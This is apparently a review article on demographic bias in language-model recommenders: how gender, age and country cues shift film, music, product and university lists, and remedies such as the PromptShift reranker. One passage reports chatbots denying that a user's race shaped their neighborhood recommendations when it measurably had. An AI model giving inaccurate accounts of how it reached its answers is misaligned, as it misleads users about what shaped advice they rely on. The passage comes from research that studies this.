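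The gender gap also depends on wording, at about 26 points between "a boy" and "a girl" but 14 between "a male" and "a female". Andre and colleagues suggest that the words have different connotations in the training text. "Boy" and "girl" also suggest a young user, so the larger gap may reflect a stereotype about children, and the test can't separate the two explanations. The test covers one genre and one small model. It shows that gender changes the list a great deal, but without data on what real girls watch, it can't show whether the change exaggerates a real difference in taste.

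Gender also affects shopping recommendations. Xu, Potka and Thomo (2026), in *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o suggest ten types of product for people described only by race and gender, and collected 225 answers. They removed words such as "she" and "Asian" from the answers and trained a classifier to tell which group each answer was for. The classifier was right 98 percent of the time for race and 70 percent for gender. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in a shop, because the prompt required the model to explain why a person from that group would need each product. The details on gender are also unclear. According to the paper's text, women's lists had distinctive words and men's did not, but its table shows the opposite.

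A recommender can guess a new user's gender and base its recommendations on that guess. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes cold-start tests in which GPT-4o received only part of a new user's profile. The paper reports that when recommending fashion, the model tended to infer gender from age and job title and to choose gendered items over neutral ones. When recommending autobiographies, it inferred political affiliation from gender, age and location. These are examples, not measured rates.

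### Age and combined identities

The most detailed results on age are for music. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Das and Sakib (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B recommend 25 songs, films or books for people such as "Ashley", a 40-year-old female chef. They then used a GPT model to assign each item to a genre and calculated how each genre's recommendations were split between groups. The models recommended more hip-hop to younger people and more blues to older people. Jazz recommendations were split 60:40 between 60-year-olds and 20-year-olds.

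Giving the model more information about the person sometimes widened the age difference. The jazz split grew to 80:20 when the prompts also described the person's family wealth, personality and home area. Those details don't indicate what music someone likes, so they may have given the model more material for stereotypes. For instance, extroverts got more hip-hop than introverts, and people in rural areas got more country music than people in cities.

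These splits show how a genre's items were divided between groups but don't give the total number. A 65:35 split could mean 13 romances for women and 7 for men, or far fewer, so Das and Sakib also trained a classifier to guess a person's group from the number of items in a single genre. Using the number of hip-hop songs, it correctly separated 20-year-olds from 60-year-olds 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Age clearly affected the lists, but many lists for the two age groups contained similar amounts of hip-hop.

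Overall averages can hide effects that appear when attributes are combined. Romantic films were split 65:35 in favor of women overall, but 88:12 among students and almost evenly among dancers. Men and women got about equal numbers of fiction books overall, but the split was 74:26 in favor of men among fashion models and 79:21 in favor of women among podcasters. With so many small subgroups, some lopsided splits will occur by chance, and the prompts also contained first names, which carry their own associations. Still, an audit that compares only all women with all men would miss the subgroup differences in fiction.

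Das and Sakib also tested a simple countermeasure, an extra prompt sentence telling the model to make its recommendations inclusive of various demographic and cultural groups. They measured the result with the statistical parity difference, the gap in how often two groups get a favorable outcome, which is zero when both get it equally often. The sentence reduced the gender gap for romantic films from 0.36 to 0.02, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 75 to 51 percent, about the same as guessing. But it widened the age gap for hip-hop from 0.29 to 0.45, and the classifier was still right 73 percent of the time.

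The gap shrank in nine of the ten comparisons, but by very different amounts. The difference in science fiction films between North Americans and South Asians fell from 0.93 to 0.07, while the difference in biographies between comedians and writers only fell from 1.00 to 0.96. A second method gave the model items from a list of supposedly neutral titles. It worked better for biographies (0.14) but left the hip-hop gap almost unchanged at 0.28. GPT had compiled the list, so the standard of neutrality came from the same kind of model that the researchers were trying to correct. They also did not test whether people would like the new recommendations, and a list can become more equal by becoming less useful to everyone.

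### Location and the Western default

Language models favor Western culture even when the prompt doesn't mention a location. For *Musical ethnocentrism in Large Language Models*, Kruspe (2025) asked ChatGPT-4 and the French model Mixtral to list the "Top 100" singers, bands, composers and other musicians. Most were from Western countries, especially the United States, and almost none were from Asia or Africa. When the models rated every country's music for qualities such as creativity and complexity, Asian and African countries again scored much lower than Western ones. The main exception was tradition, for which India, for example, scored high.

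Changing the language of the prompt made little difference. Spanish prompts produced slightly more musicians from Spain and South America, and Chinese prompts slightly more from China. A listener in Shanghai who writes in Chinese may therefore still get a mostly Western list. Kruspe points out that some users may expect such a list when they ask for a top 100, but a recommender that uses the model as a component would pass on the preference for Western musicians even though no one asked for it.

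Andre and colleagues found the same default in their cold-start test of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma. Films from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand made up 91.3 percent of the recommendations for a user with no attributes, the same as for "a German" and close to the 94.0 percent for "an American". The share fell to 48.0 percent for "a Chinese" and 22.0 percent for "a Japanese", so adding the word "Japanese" replaced about 14 of the 20 films.

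The catalog may partly explain the default toward Western films, since the researchers do not report how many of its 500 films were Western. But it had enough other films to fill most of a Japanese user's list, so the model did not have to choose so many Western ones for everybody else.

The strangest figure is 96.0 percent for "an African", which is higher than for a user with no location. Andre and colleagues call it anomalous and suggest that quirks in the training data may have caused it. Another possible explanation is that the catalog, a list of the world's highest-rated films, includes many Japanese titles and probably very few African ones, so the model may have had few matching films to recommend. In either case, one user who gives a non-Western location can get a list built almost entirely around it, while another gets the default.

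Both patterns also occur in recommendations with more at stake than a film. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to recommend master's programs to students described by nationality, gender and economic background. The basic prompt did not mention the students' past studies or interests. The students came from 40 countries, but 52 to 80 percent of the recommendations, depending on the model, were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom.

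The recommended universities should have varied more with the student's nationality, although some concentration in those two countries is reasonable because they have many highly ranked universities. The prompt asked for places where the student had a good chance of acceptance, and a famous university abroad is often a poor answer for someone with little money. Gender, however, had too much influence on the recommended subjects. Shailya and colleagues found that the models steered women toward social sciences and development studies, men toward engineering and computer science, and transgender students toward gender studies and social work.

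Regional stereotypes also influence which genres people get. Das and Sakib found more classical music in the lists for South Asians and Eastern Europeans, and more science fiction films in those for North Americans. Their classifier could tell North Americans from South Asians every time using only the number of science fiction films.

### Which of the three matters most?

Andre and colleagues' gender and location figures can't be compared directly, because they come from different models. FaiRLLM allows a direct comparison. *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Sah, Lian and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and lists of 25 titles. The table shows the gaps in Jaccard similarity between the groups whose lists were most and least like the neutral list.

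| Attribute | ChatGPT, films | ChatGPT, songs | Gemini, films | Gemini, songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.193 | 0.048 | 0.071 | 0.103 |
| Gender | 0.087 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.039 |
| Age | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.033 | 0.054 |

Country ranks first in every column, while the order of gender and age varies. The comparison slightly favors country, because the gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of groups, and the test includes more countries than genders or age groups. However, country also ranks first on standard deviation, which depends less on the number of groups. The Gemini columns are less reliable. In the same table, Gemini's film results on both rank-based measures match the 2023 ChatGPT results for music to four decimal places. This is presumably a copying error, but it raises doubts about the other figures.

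Country also had a larger effect than age or gender on a different task. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 mini, on situations in which a cultural norm conflicts with a personal preference. In one, a dinner guest in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. Changing the country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, compared with 1 percent for age and 0.7 percent for gender.

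Country would be expected to matter most in this test, because the test is about norms rather than recommendations and the country determines which norm applies. The researchers also surveyed 200 people in five countries. The country in the scenario was also the strongest predictor of their answers, while age and gender had no significant effect. A strong response to country can therefore be reasonable. The result supports the ranking in FaiRLLM only loosely, and it can't show that gender is unimportant for films, where Gemma cut the action films for girls by more than half.

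### Model size

Andre and colleagues found no steady improvement with model size. On films and songs, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma diverged least from the neutral list. The smallest version diverged most, largely because it followed the instructions poorly and sometimes recommended items that were not in the catalog. The 12-billion-parameter version followed the instructions better but diverged more than the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers think it may overemphasize the user's attributes, for example by favoring French items more strongly for a French user.

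If they are right, a model that is better at using its prompt will also be better at using a demographic fact in it, unless its developers train it otherwise. Three sizes of one model are not much evidence, and all three are tiny by current standards. Andre and colleagues leave open whether models with more than 70 billion parameters would be still more sensitive to these facts or would handle them more fairly. Their prompts and film titles were also in English, which may have strengthened the Western default, although Kruspe's results suggest that translating the prompts would not have removed it.

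## Do demographic cues still matter when the user's history is known?

A user's own choices predict their taste far better than their gender does, and a handful of them should make gender nearly irrelevant. Suppose again that 70 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women on a film service prefer action to romance, and that people choose a film from their preferred genre 80 percent of the time. A man and a woman join, and each watches four action films and one romance. The romance cancels out one of the action films, so someone who prefers action is (0.8/0.2)³ = 64 times as likely to have this record as someone who prefers romance. By Bayes' rule, the man now has a 99 percent chance of preferring action and the woman a 98 percent chance. The difference between them has shrunk from 30 percentage points to less than 2.

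A recommender that weighed evidence this way would barely react to a user's stated gender if the prompt also included a viewing history. Most of the audits described so far can't show whether language models behave like that, because their prompts included little or nothing about the user's taste. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tested this with histories of 25 items.

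### One extra sentence in the prompt

Their method, PromptShift, is a paired-prompt audit. The basic prompt lists 25 films or songs the user liked and requests 30 new titles, of which the first 20 count as the recommendations. The second prompt is identical except for one added factual sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions of the sentence give an age group (young adult, middle-aged or older) or both gender and age. No version mentions what women or older people tend to like or instructs the model to consider the attribute.

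Gan and Dong ran these prompts on GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model. They took histories from up to 600 users in each of two datasets, MovieLens 1M and Last.fm 1K, which records about 19 million plays by nearly 1,000 listeners. They used the oldest 72 percent of each user's record as the history, the next 8 percent to tune the method, and the most recent 20 percent to see what the user went on to like. Everyone in the test had at least 25 liked items in the oldest part, so the results apply to established users, not necessarily to someone with five or ten items.

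### Measuring how much a list changes

The first measure, Drift, compares a list with the one the model produces from the history alone. Jaccard similarity ignores order, but Drift gives more weight to the top of the list, where people look first. It equals 1 − RBO, where RBO stands for rank-biased overlap:

RBO = ((1 − p)/p) · Σ (X_d/d) · p^d + (X_K/K) · p^K.

X_d is the number of titles that appear in the first d places of both lists, and the sum runs from d = 1 to K. With K = 20 and p = 0.9, each place counts for 10 percent less than the one before. Drift is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no titles in common. It is 0.26 if two lists differ only in first place and 0.007 if they differ only in twentieth place.

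Gan and Dong wrote three rewordings of the basic instruction to measure how much Drift any change of wording would cause. One tells the model to "infer this viewer's movie preferences" from the history and recommend matching films. The rewordings keep the meaning and add nothing about the user. Three make a better baseline than one because a single phrasing might be unusually disruptive. Only Drift beyond this baseline can count as an effect of the demographic sentence.

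Without such a control, a large change is hard to interpret. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) kept histories of up to 20 items fixed and changed only "woman" to "man" in the prompts of six open models. The average change on MovieLens was 0.453 on a similar rank-based measure, about the same as the 0.452 to 0.495 that harmless rewordings produced in PromptShift. The measured gender effect could therefore be mostly sensitivity to wording, though the comparison is rough because the models differ and Lu and colleagues compared lists of 10 titles.

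### Measuring where the list moves

The second measure, SliceShift, shows whether the new titles are ones that the named group particularly likes. It starts from a table of popularity scores, which Gan and Dong built from the users' records. The score of item i in group g is

φ(i, g) = (users in g who liked i) / (users in g who liked the group's favorite item),

so the group's favorite always scores 1. For groups of fewer than 30 users, they blend the score with the one for all users, since a few people's tastes could otherwise distort it. For Last.fm, they also convert the scores to percentile ranks, because most of them would otherwise be close to zero.

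A film can be popular among women simply because it is popular with everyone. Subtracting its score among all users leaves the part that is specific to the group:

Δφ(i, g) = φ(i, g) − φ(i, all).

SliceShift is the average Δφ of the list with the demographic sentence minus that of the list from the history alone. In the example given with the formula, one film scores 0.55 in the group and 0.45 overall, so its Δφ is 0.10. Another scores 0.30 and 0.40, so its Δφ is −0.10. If the demographic sentence causes the first film to replace the second on a list of 20, SliceShift is 0.20/20 = 0.01. A hit that scores 0.96 in the group and 0.95 overall would hardly affect SliceShift.

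A list can have a high Drift and a SliceShift near zero, which would mean that many titles changed but the new ones were no more typical of the group.

### A small effect in a consistent direction

These are the results, averaged over the gender, age and combined versions of the sentence:

| Data | Model | Drift from rewording | Drift from demographic sentence | Difference | SliceShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
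| MovieLens | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.495 | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.060 |
| MovieLens | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.464 | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.055 |
| MovieLens | Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Last.fm | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.027 | 0.068 |
| Last.fm | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.583 | 0.616 | 0.033 | 0.061 |
| Last.fm | Qwen3-8B | 0.576 | 0.624 | 0.049 | 0.065 |

Rewording alone changed about half of each list. The demographic sentence increased Drift by only 0.027 to 0.076. For comparison, replacing only the tenth title in a list gives a Drift of 0.026, and replacing only the fifth gives 0.067.

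SliceShift was positive in all six settings, so the lists moved toward titles that the named group likes more than other users do. On MovieLens, the shift is equivalent to changing about six of the 20 titles in the way the illustration describes. The sentence can cause a shift this large while adding so little Drift because about half the list changes with any new wording, and the sentence can influence which titles fill that half without making it larger. The added Drift may therefore understate the sentence's effect.

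The evidence has some gaps. Gan and Dong report Drift for the rewordings as a baseline, but not SliceShift, which is the more important measure. SliceShift should be close to zero for them, since the rewordings give the model no reason to favor one group's titles. The paper also has no significance tests. Six positive results out of six would occur by luck only once in 64 tries if the settings were independent, but they aren't, because all three models received the same users' histories. And the rewordings replace an instruction, whereas the demographic cue adds a sentence, so some of the extra Drift might also have appeared with an irrelevant addition, such as the year the user opened the account.

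The published averages don't separate gender from age. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, changing "in their 20s" to "in their 50s" altered the lists more than changing the gender did for films (0.631 against 0.453) and books (0.817 against 0.684), but less for video games (0.582 against 0.676). Those figures have no baseline for how much rewording alone alters the lists, but that effect should be about the same for both attributes, so comparing the two is more informative than the totals.

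PromptShift also states the attribute only as a line from a profile. A real prompt may instead signal it through a first name, a dialect or an earlier conversation. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared these three cues with explicit labels, and the conclusions depended on the cue. The effect of 0.06 for the profile line may therefore not predict the effect of a name well.

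### How the reranker works

Gan and Dong also propose a remedy that leaves the prompt and the model unchanged and reorders the output. It uses the same popularity table and works in five steps:

1. The model generates 30 titles from the prompt with the demographic sentence. Because the final list has only 20 places, titles from the last ten can still move up into it.
2. The first five titles keep their places, since the model's best guesses are probably there.
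3. Every other title gets a score for its original position, r = 0.2 + 0.8 · (0.9^position − 0.9^30) / (1 − 0.9^30). This falls from 0.61 for the sixth title to 0.20 for the thirtieth.
4. The reranker calculates how mainstream the user is within the group. It averages the φ(i, g) of the items in the user's history, which gives m_u, and compares this with the average for all users in the test, m. The result is a weight α = 0.7 + 0.2 · (m_u − m)/m, with limits of 0.5 and 0.9.
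5. Each title's final score is α · r + (1 − α) · (1 − φ(i, g)). The titles with the highest scores fill places 6 to 20.

The second part of the final score is higher for titles that are less popular in the user's group. For example, suppose the tenth title is a favorite among women (φ = 0.9) and the twenty-fifth is not (φ = 0.2). For a woman with average tastes, α is 0.7 and the titles score 0.35 and 0.40, so the twenty-fifth overtakes the tenth. If her history is 50% more mainstream than average, α is 0.8 and the scores are 0.38 and 0.34, so the favorite stays ahead. The reasoning is that someone who has often chosen what other women like has shown that these recommendations suit her, while someone who rarely does should get fewer of them.

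### What the reranker achieved

Gan and Dong compared the full method with two simpler versions. One penalizes titles that are popular among all users and the other penalizes titles that are popular in the user's group, both with the same weight for everyone. The table shows averages over the six settings:

| Method | Drift | SliceShift | HitRate@20 | MRR@20 | NDCG@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 0.5827 | 0.0612 | 0.8423 | 0.4775 | 0.4957 |
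| Penalty on general popularity | 0.5810 | 0.0650 | 0.7421 | 0.4726 | 0.4739 |
| Penalty on popularity in the group | 0.5540 | 0.0480 | 0.8411 | 0.4809 | 0.4804 |
| Full PromptShift reranker | 0.5423 | 0.0230 | 0.8845 | 0.5032 | 0.4866 |

HitRate@20 is the share of users whose list contains at least one title they went on to like. MRR@20 is the average of 1 divided by the position of the first such title, and NDCG@20 counts all such titles, with more weight on those ranked higher.

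The full reranker cut SliceShift by 62 percent. It also reduced Drift to 0.012 above the average for the rewordings, which removed most of the extra change from the demographic sentence. Four more users in every hundred got at least one title they liked. NDCG fell slightly, which suggests that some users with several good titles now found them lower on their lists. There were exceptions to these averages. With Gemini on MovieLens, for example, HitRate fell from 0.898 to 0.887.

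The penalty on general popularity had the opposite of the intended effect. It raised SliceShift to 0.0650, and the share of users with a hit fell by 10 percentage points. The three films in the illustration help explain this. Their scores among all users are 0.95, 0.45 and 0.40, so a penalty on general popularity hits the universal favorite hardest and treats the other two almost alike. But one of them is especially popular in the group (0.55) and the other is unusually unpopular there (0.30). Removing universal favorites thus frees up places that titles typical of the group can fill. A service that adds less popular titles to make its lists more diverse may therefore leave group stereotypes in place or even strengthen them. (Exploration is a separate remedy with a different purpose.)

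The reranker is also almost guaranteed to lower SliceShift, because SliceShift rises with φ(i, g) and the reranker penalizes φ(i, g) from the same table. An independent test would measure the shift with data from other users. Difficulty@20, an accuracy measure that Gan and Dong designed, has a similar problem. It rose from 21.2 to 26.0, but it gives more credit for titles that are less popular in the group, which are the ones the reranker promotes. HitRate, MRR and NDCG don't use the table, so they are better evidence that users got suitable titles.

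However, with Qwen3-8B on Last.fm, MRR rose from 0.425 to 0.536, which is more than reranking could achieve if the first five titles kept their places. Reranking could then help only users with no hit among those five, and their first hit could come sixth at best, for a score of 1/6. That limits the rise in MRR to just under 0.1. Either the first five titles moved in that test, or one of the numbers is wrong.

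It is also unclear which part of the full method makes it better than the simpler group penalty. The full method adds both the personal weight and the five fixed places, and no test adds only one of them.

### Was the demographic sentence worth including?

Leaving the demographic sentence out of the prompt would bring SliceShift to zero by definition, without any reranking. The reranker is therefore useful only if the sentence has to stay or improves the recommendations in some other way. Gan and Dong's tables don't show whether it improves them, because they report accuracy only for lists made with the sentence, before and after reranking, and not for lists made from the history alone. If the history-only list had a HitRate of 0.89, the reranker would only be repairing damage caused by the sentence. If it had a HitRate of 0.80, the sentence would be helping people find films they like, and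 the movement toward the group's favorites might be part of the reason. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) proposes comparing both lists with the user's real preferences, which would distinguish the two cases.

Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, made the missing comparison with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their prompts contained up to 20 items from each user's past, either alone or with three attributes: gender, age and occupation for films, and gender, age and country for music. The table shows NDCG for lists of ten:

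| Model | Films, history only | Films, with attributes | Music, history only | Music, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.231 | 0.215 | 0.462 | 0.463 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.406 | 0.415 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.200 | 0.208 | 0.310 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.207 | 0.221 | 0.241 | 0.198 |

The attributes raised five of the eight scores and lowered three. The largest gain was 0.014, and the largest loss was 0.102, a third of Ministral's accuracy on music. Rampisela and colleagues suggest that Ministral's relatively strong gender bias may explain this loss. In a third test, on job recommendations, the attributes were the user's degree, field of study and years of experience. These should be more relevant to a job than gender is to a film, but adding them lowered all four models' scores, which were already very low. The models are small and date from 2024, so a stronger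 model might make better use of the same facts. Still, the results agree with the calculation at the start of this section, in which gender added almost nothing to a record of five films.

The reranker also has drawbacks. It needs to know which group a user belongs to, so a service has to store the user's gender or age, or guess it and risk correcting for the wrong group. It also penalizes everything that is popular in the group, including titles that are just as popular with everyone else. The film that scores 0.96 among women and 0.95 overall has almost nothing to do with gender, but it loses more points than the film that is disproportionately popular with women. The penalty is strongest for people with unusual histories. A woman who mostly watches obscure documentaries may still want to see the year's biggest hit, but the reranker moves it down her list unless it is among the first five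 titles. The method also can't recover a suitable film that the model left out of its 30 candidates because of the demographic sentence.

Wu and He (2026), in *FAIDER*, avoid this last limit by intervening while the model is still building the list. For each place, the model proposes several titles, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

log(probability of the title) − λ · (disparity).

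The system turns the list so far into a vector that represents its meaning. The disparity is the largest distance between that vector and the reference recommendations for users who have similar histories but belong to another group. The penalty weight λ rises after a finished list exceeds a preset limit and falls slightly after one that doesn't. In Wu and He's experiments, this method produced more similar recommendations across groups and better rankings than methods that rewrite the prompt after a violation. It also requires the group label, as well as the model's probabilities for the titles, which PromptShift does not need. It pulls each user's recommendations toward those of similar users in other groups, which is a good target only if those recommendations are good.

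### Better taste information or more demographics?

Designers can try to improve recommendations by adding facts about the person or by describing their taste better. *Decoupling Popularity Bias and User Fairness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems* (Hamad, 2025), a master's thesis at Aalto University and KTH, tested both with GPT-4.1-nano. It used 72 prompts for each of the 6,040 users in MovieLens 1M, or 434,880 in total. The prompts combined three ways of choosing five films from the user's history, four levels of demographic detail and six instructions about popularity.

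The five films were either the user's favorites, the most recent ones, or three they rated highly and two they rated poorly. A hit means the ten recommendations include at least one other film that the user rated 3 or higher. The table shows the share of users with a hit for the plain request and for one that also asks for films from a wider range of years.

| Films in the prompt | Request | No attributes | Gender and age | Gender, age and occupation |
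|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorites | Plain | 0.769 | 0.712 | 0.678 |
| Recent | Plain | 0.760 | 0.700 | 0.668 |
| Liked and disliked | Plain | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.888 |
| Favorites | Wider range of years | 0.694 | 0.737 | 0.699 |
| Recent | Wider range of years | 0.729 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
| Liked and disliked | Wider range of years | 0.848 | 0.876 | 0.869 |

Replacing two of the favorites with disliked films raised the hit rate for the plain request by 16 percentage points, from 0.769 to 0.931, without any demographic information. Knowing what someone dislikes may help a model a great deal. But the films recommended with this mixed profile were also more popular than those the user usually watched, while those recommended with the other two profiles were less popular. MovieLens users rated about 166 films each on average, so a list of well-known titles is likely to contain at least one that the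 user has seen and liked. Part of the 16 points may therefore come from recommending popular films rather than from matching the user's taste better.

Adding gender and age to the plain request lowered the hit rate by 4 to 6 points with all three profiles, and adding occupation as well lowered it further. When the request asked for a wider range of years, adding gender and age raised the hit rate by 3 to 4 points. With 6,040 users, these differences are too large to be explained by chance in which users were chosen. The best result in the table used no demographic attributes. Whether demographics helped depended on an unrelated instruction, which makes it hard to justify including them for accuracy.

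The thesis is less reliable on how much the attributes changed the lists. With the plain request, lists with and without gender and age had four or five of their ten films in common. But Hamad used a setting that makes the model's answers partly random and didn't repeat or reword the prompts, so much of the difference could have appeared without the attributes. Hamad also concludes that even minimal demographic information halves the overlap with the neutral list, from 0.241 to 0.122. But the 0.241 average includes cases in which the neutral list is compared with itself, which always gives an overlap of 1. These cases all come from the plain request. When it is excluded, the averages are 0.089 without attributes and 0.083 with gender and age, so the drop almost disappears.

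## When does personalization become stereotyping?

A stereotyped recommendation can still be good, so it isn't necessarily unfair. Researchers judge fairness in at least four ways, and the results differ most when the demographic attribute is relevant to the request or when a wrong guess has serious consequences.

### Four views

On the evidence view, group trends are real information, and a service that ignores them gives new users worse recommendations. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites an earlier finding that tailoring answers to demographic groups made the answers more helpful. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, add that ignoring differences can produce plain mistakes, as when Google's Gemini suggested the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks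 for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. But the differences they want models to recognize concern facts, laws and harmful remarks, not tastes. Even an accurate group average is wrong about many people's tastes.

Suppose a service recommends one film a week to each of 1,000 women, of whom 600 prefer romance to action and 400 prefer action. Over ten weeks, always recommending romance produces 4,000 wrong recommendations, while tossing a coin for each recommendation produces about 5,000. Always recommending romance is therefore better on average, but all 4,000 errors fall on the same 400 women, who get the wrong film every week. With the coin tosses, only about one of the 1,000 women would get the wrong film all ten weeks.

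Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, found a similar pattern when language models predicted people's values. They had seven models predict how 1,000 World Values Survey respondents answered 55 questions, with and without a profile that included each person's age, education, occupation and continent. The profile improved the predictions of five models. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation with people's own answers rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81 percent of respondents, GPT-5.1's predictions were closer to the typical answers of the respondent's group than the respondent's own answers were. The answers of a randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer about 50 percent of the time.

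An ideal forecaster who knew only a person's group would predict the group's typical answers for everyone in it and score 100 percent on this measure, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.1 exaggerated the differences between groups. The loss of individuality comes from relying on a profile, and more accurate group data would not fix it.

The equal-treatment view counts any change that a sensitive attribute causes in recommendations as bias. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (Salinas, Shah and colleagues, 2023) applies this view to job recommendations. On this view, gender and nationality should not influence the answer, so every group should get roughly the same mix of jobs. An auditor can check this without knowing anyone's preferences. But one list for everybody can suit the majority much better than everyone else.

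*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a recommender should use someone's identity only when that person wants it to (the request view), and that a chatbot should always disclose when identity influenced its recommendations. The difficulty with the request view is deciding what counts as a request.

The consequences view focuses on how much a wrong guess harms people, whether they can notice and correct it, and whether the same people are harmed repeatedly. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) come close to this view in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* when they ask whether repeated stereotyped advice narrows the opportunities people consider. This view is the hardest to apply because it requires data on people's lives, and most audits collect only lists of recommendations.

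### Four cases

Someone who sets a film service to Italian probably wants films they can follow in Italian. They chose the setting themselves, so the evidence view and the request view both support using it, and a wrong guess does little harm. The changed list counts as biased only under a strict version of the equal-treatment view, which is a good reason to doubt that version. However, the setting is much weaker evidence that the person wants films made in Italy. A student in Lugano, in Italian-speaking Switzerland, may want Hollywood films dubbed into Italian, and a list full of Fellini films would rest on an assumption about what Italian speakers enjoy.

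Local news is an even easier case, because location determines which stories are relevant. A flood warning for Leeds matters to people in Leeds whatever they like to read. But a news service could also use a postcode to guess whether a reader is rich or conservative, and choose national political stories to match. The postcode would then be a proxy for wealth or politics, and its relevance to local news wouldn't justify using it that way.

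The four views lead to different answers on whether a service should recommend romance films to users because they are women. Under the evidence view, it may recommend some if its own records show that women favor them. Under the equal-treatment and request views, it should not. Under the consequences view, the answer depends on how varied the list is. A woman who doesn't want romances can scroll past one in a few seconds, but ranking can fill the whole list with them, leaving her no other films to click on to correct it.

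Even accurate statistics can be the wrong kind of evidence for recommending jobs. Suppose 90 percent of secretaries are women, but only 3 percent of working women are secretaries. A system that recommends secretarial work to women because most secretaries are women would then be suggesting a job that few working women do. The figures also reflect who got which jobs in the past, not what a particular applicant can do or would enjoy. An applicant who is never shown engineering vacancies can't tell that the system has left them out.

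In all four cases, it helps to establish whether the attribute is relevant to the request before deciding how to use it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer fairness questions by first judging whether group differences mattered and then choosing an answer. This approach gave the best recognition of relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. The questions were multiple-choice and not about recommendations, and the correct answers depended on the values of the people who wrote them.

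### What counts as a request?

Kantharuban and colleagues tested whether chatbots distinguish between users who want their race considered and users who only reveal it. They sent about 120,000 artificial requests to seven chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. Half were for recommendations of American universities and half for neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race outright, such as "keep in mind, I am Black". Others only hinted at it, through dialect or by mentioning something associated with a group, such as volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. A baseline group gave no hint of their race.

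The researchers looked up the population of each recommended place in US government data and calculated the average share of people of the user's race. They also had a follow-up message ask each chatbot whether race had influenced its recommendations. These are the results for Black users who asked about neighborhoods:

| Chatbot | No sign of race | Race revealed, chatbot denied using it | Race revealed, chatbot acknowledged using it |
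|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.5% | 17.1% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 12.4% | 46.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 17.8% | 46.8% |

When users stated their race, the chatbots nearly always acknowledged using it, except with White users. When users only hinted at it, the chatbots acknowledged it at most 7.7 percent of the time. Yet the recommendations for Black, Hispanic and Asian users moved toward their own group even when the chatbot denied any influence. A user therefore can't rely on asking. (The denial need not be a lie in the human sense. The chatbot writes a new answer based on the conversation so far, and has no record of how it chose the neighborhoods.)

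The hints changed the recommendations much less than explicit statements did, and dialect alone had little effect. Some of the shift may have been reasonable. A person who volunteers with Black communities might want to live near them whatever their own race, and the test can't separate an inference about race from a response to that interest.

The reasons chatbots gave for their choices are harder to defend. When users expressed the same transportation needs and differed only in dialect, the answers emphasized buses and subways for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and car access for Asian users. In the university task, Black users heard more about part-time work and Hispanic users about lenient admissions.

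The test also shows that, under the request view, people who make no request get a default list that is not neutral. White users got nearly the same recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, so the default already suited them, while everyone else had to disclose more to get a list that reflected them. Equal treatment has the same problem if it means giving everyone the default list.

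The other problem is that users who ask a system to consider an attribute don't necessarily say how. When users stated that they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighborhoods where only 7.8 percent of the three cities' Black residents lived, compared with more than 50 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A Black user who wants their race considered hasn't asked to see the same few neighborhoods as every other Black user.

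Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, built a test for voice assistants on the principle that assistants should adapt to users only when asked. For gender, they struggled to find requests that an assistant could personalize without stereotypes. They settled on health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, and on choices between products identical except for a label such as "men's" or "women's". They did not test adaptation to old age, because it would have required assumptions about older people's abilities or needs. Across eight models, stating the speaker's age or gender in text improved personalization when users wanted it, but also made answers more stereotyped when they didn't.

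### Does personality explain the differences?

Sah argues in *PerFairX* that paired-prompt audits may mistake real differences in preference for discrimination, and suggests personality as one neglected source of those differences. A researcher could test this by comparing the recommendations given to men and women with the same personality. Personality might account for the gap between men's and women's lists if the matched lists were alike, but not if they differed as much as they did without matching on personality.

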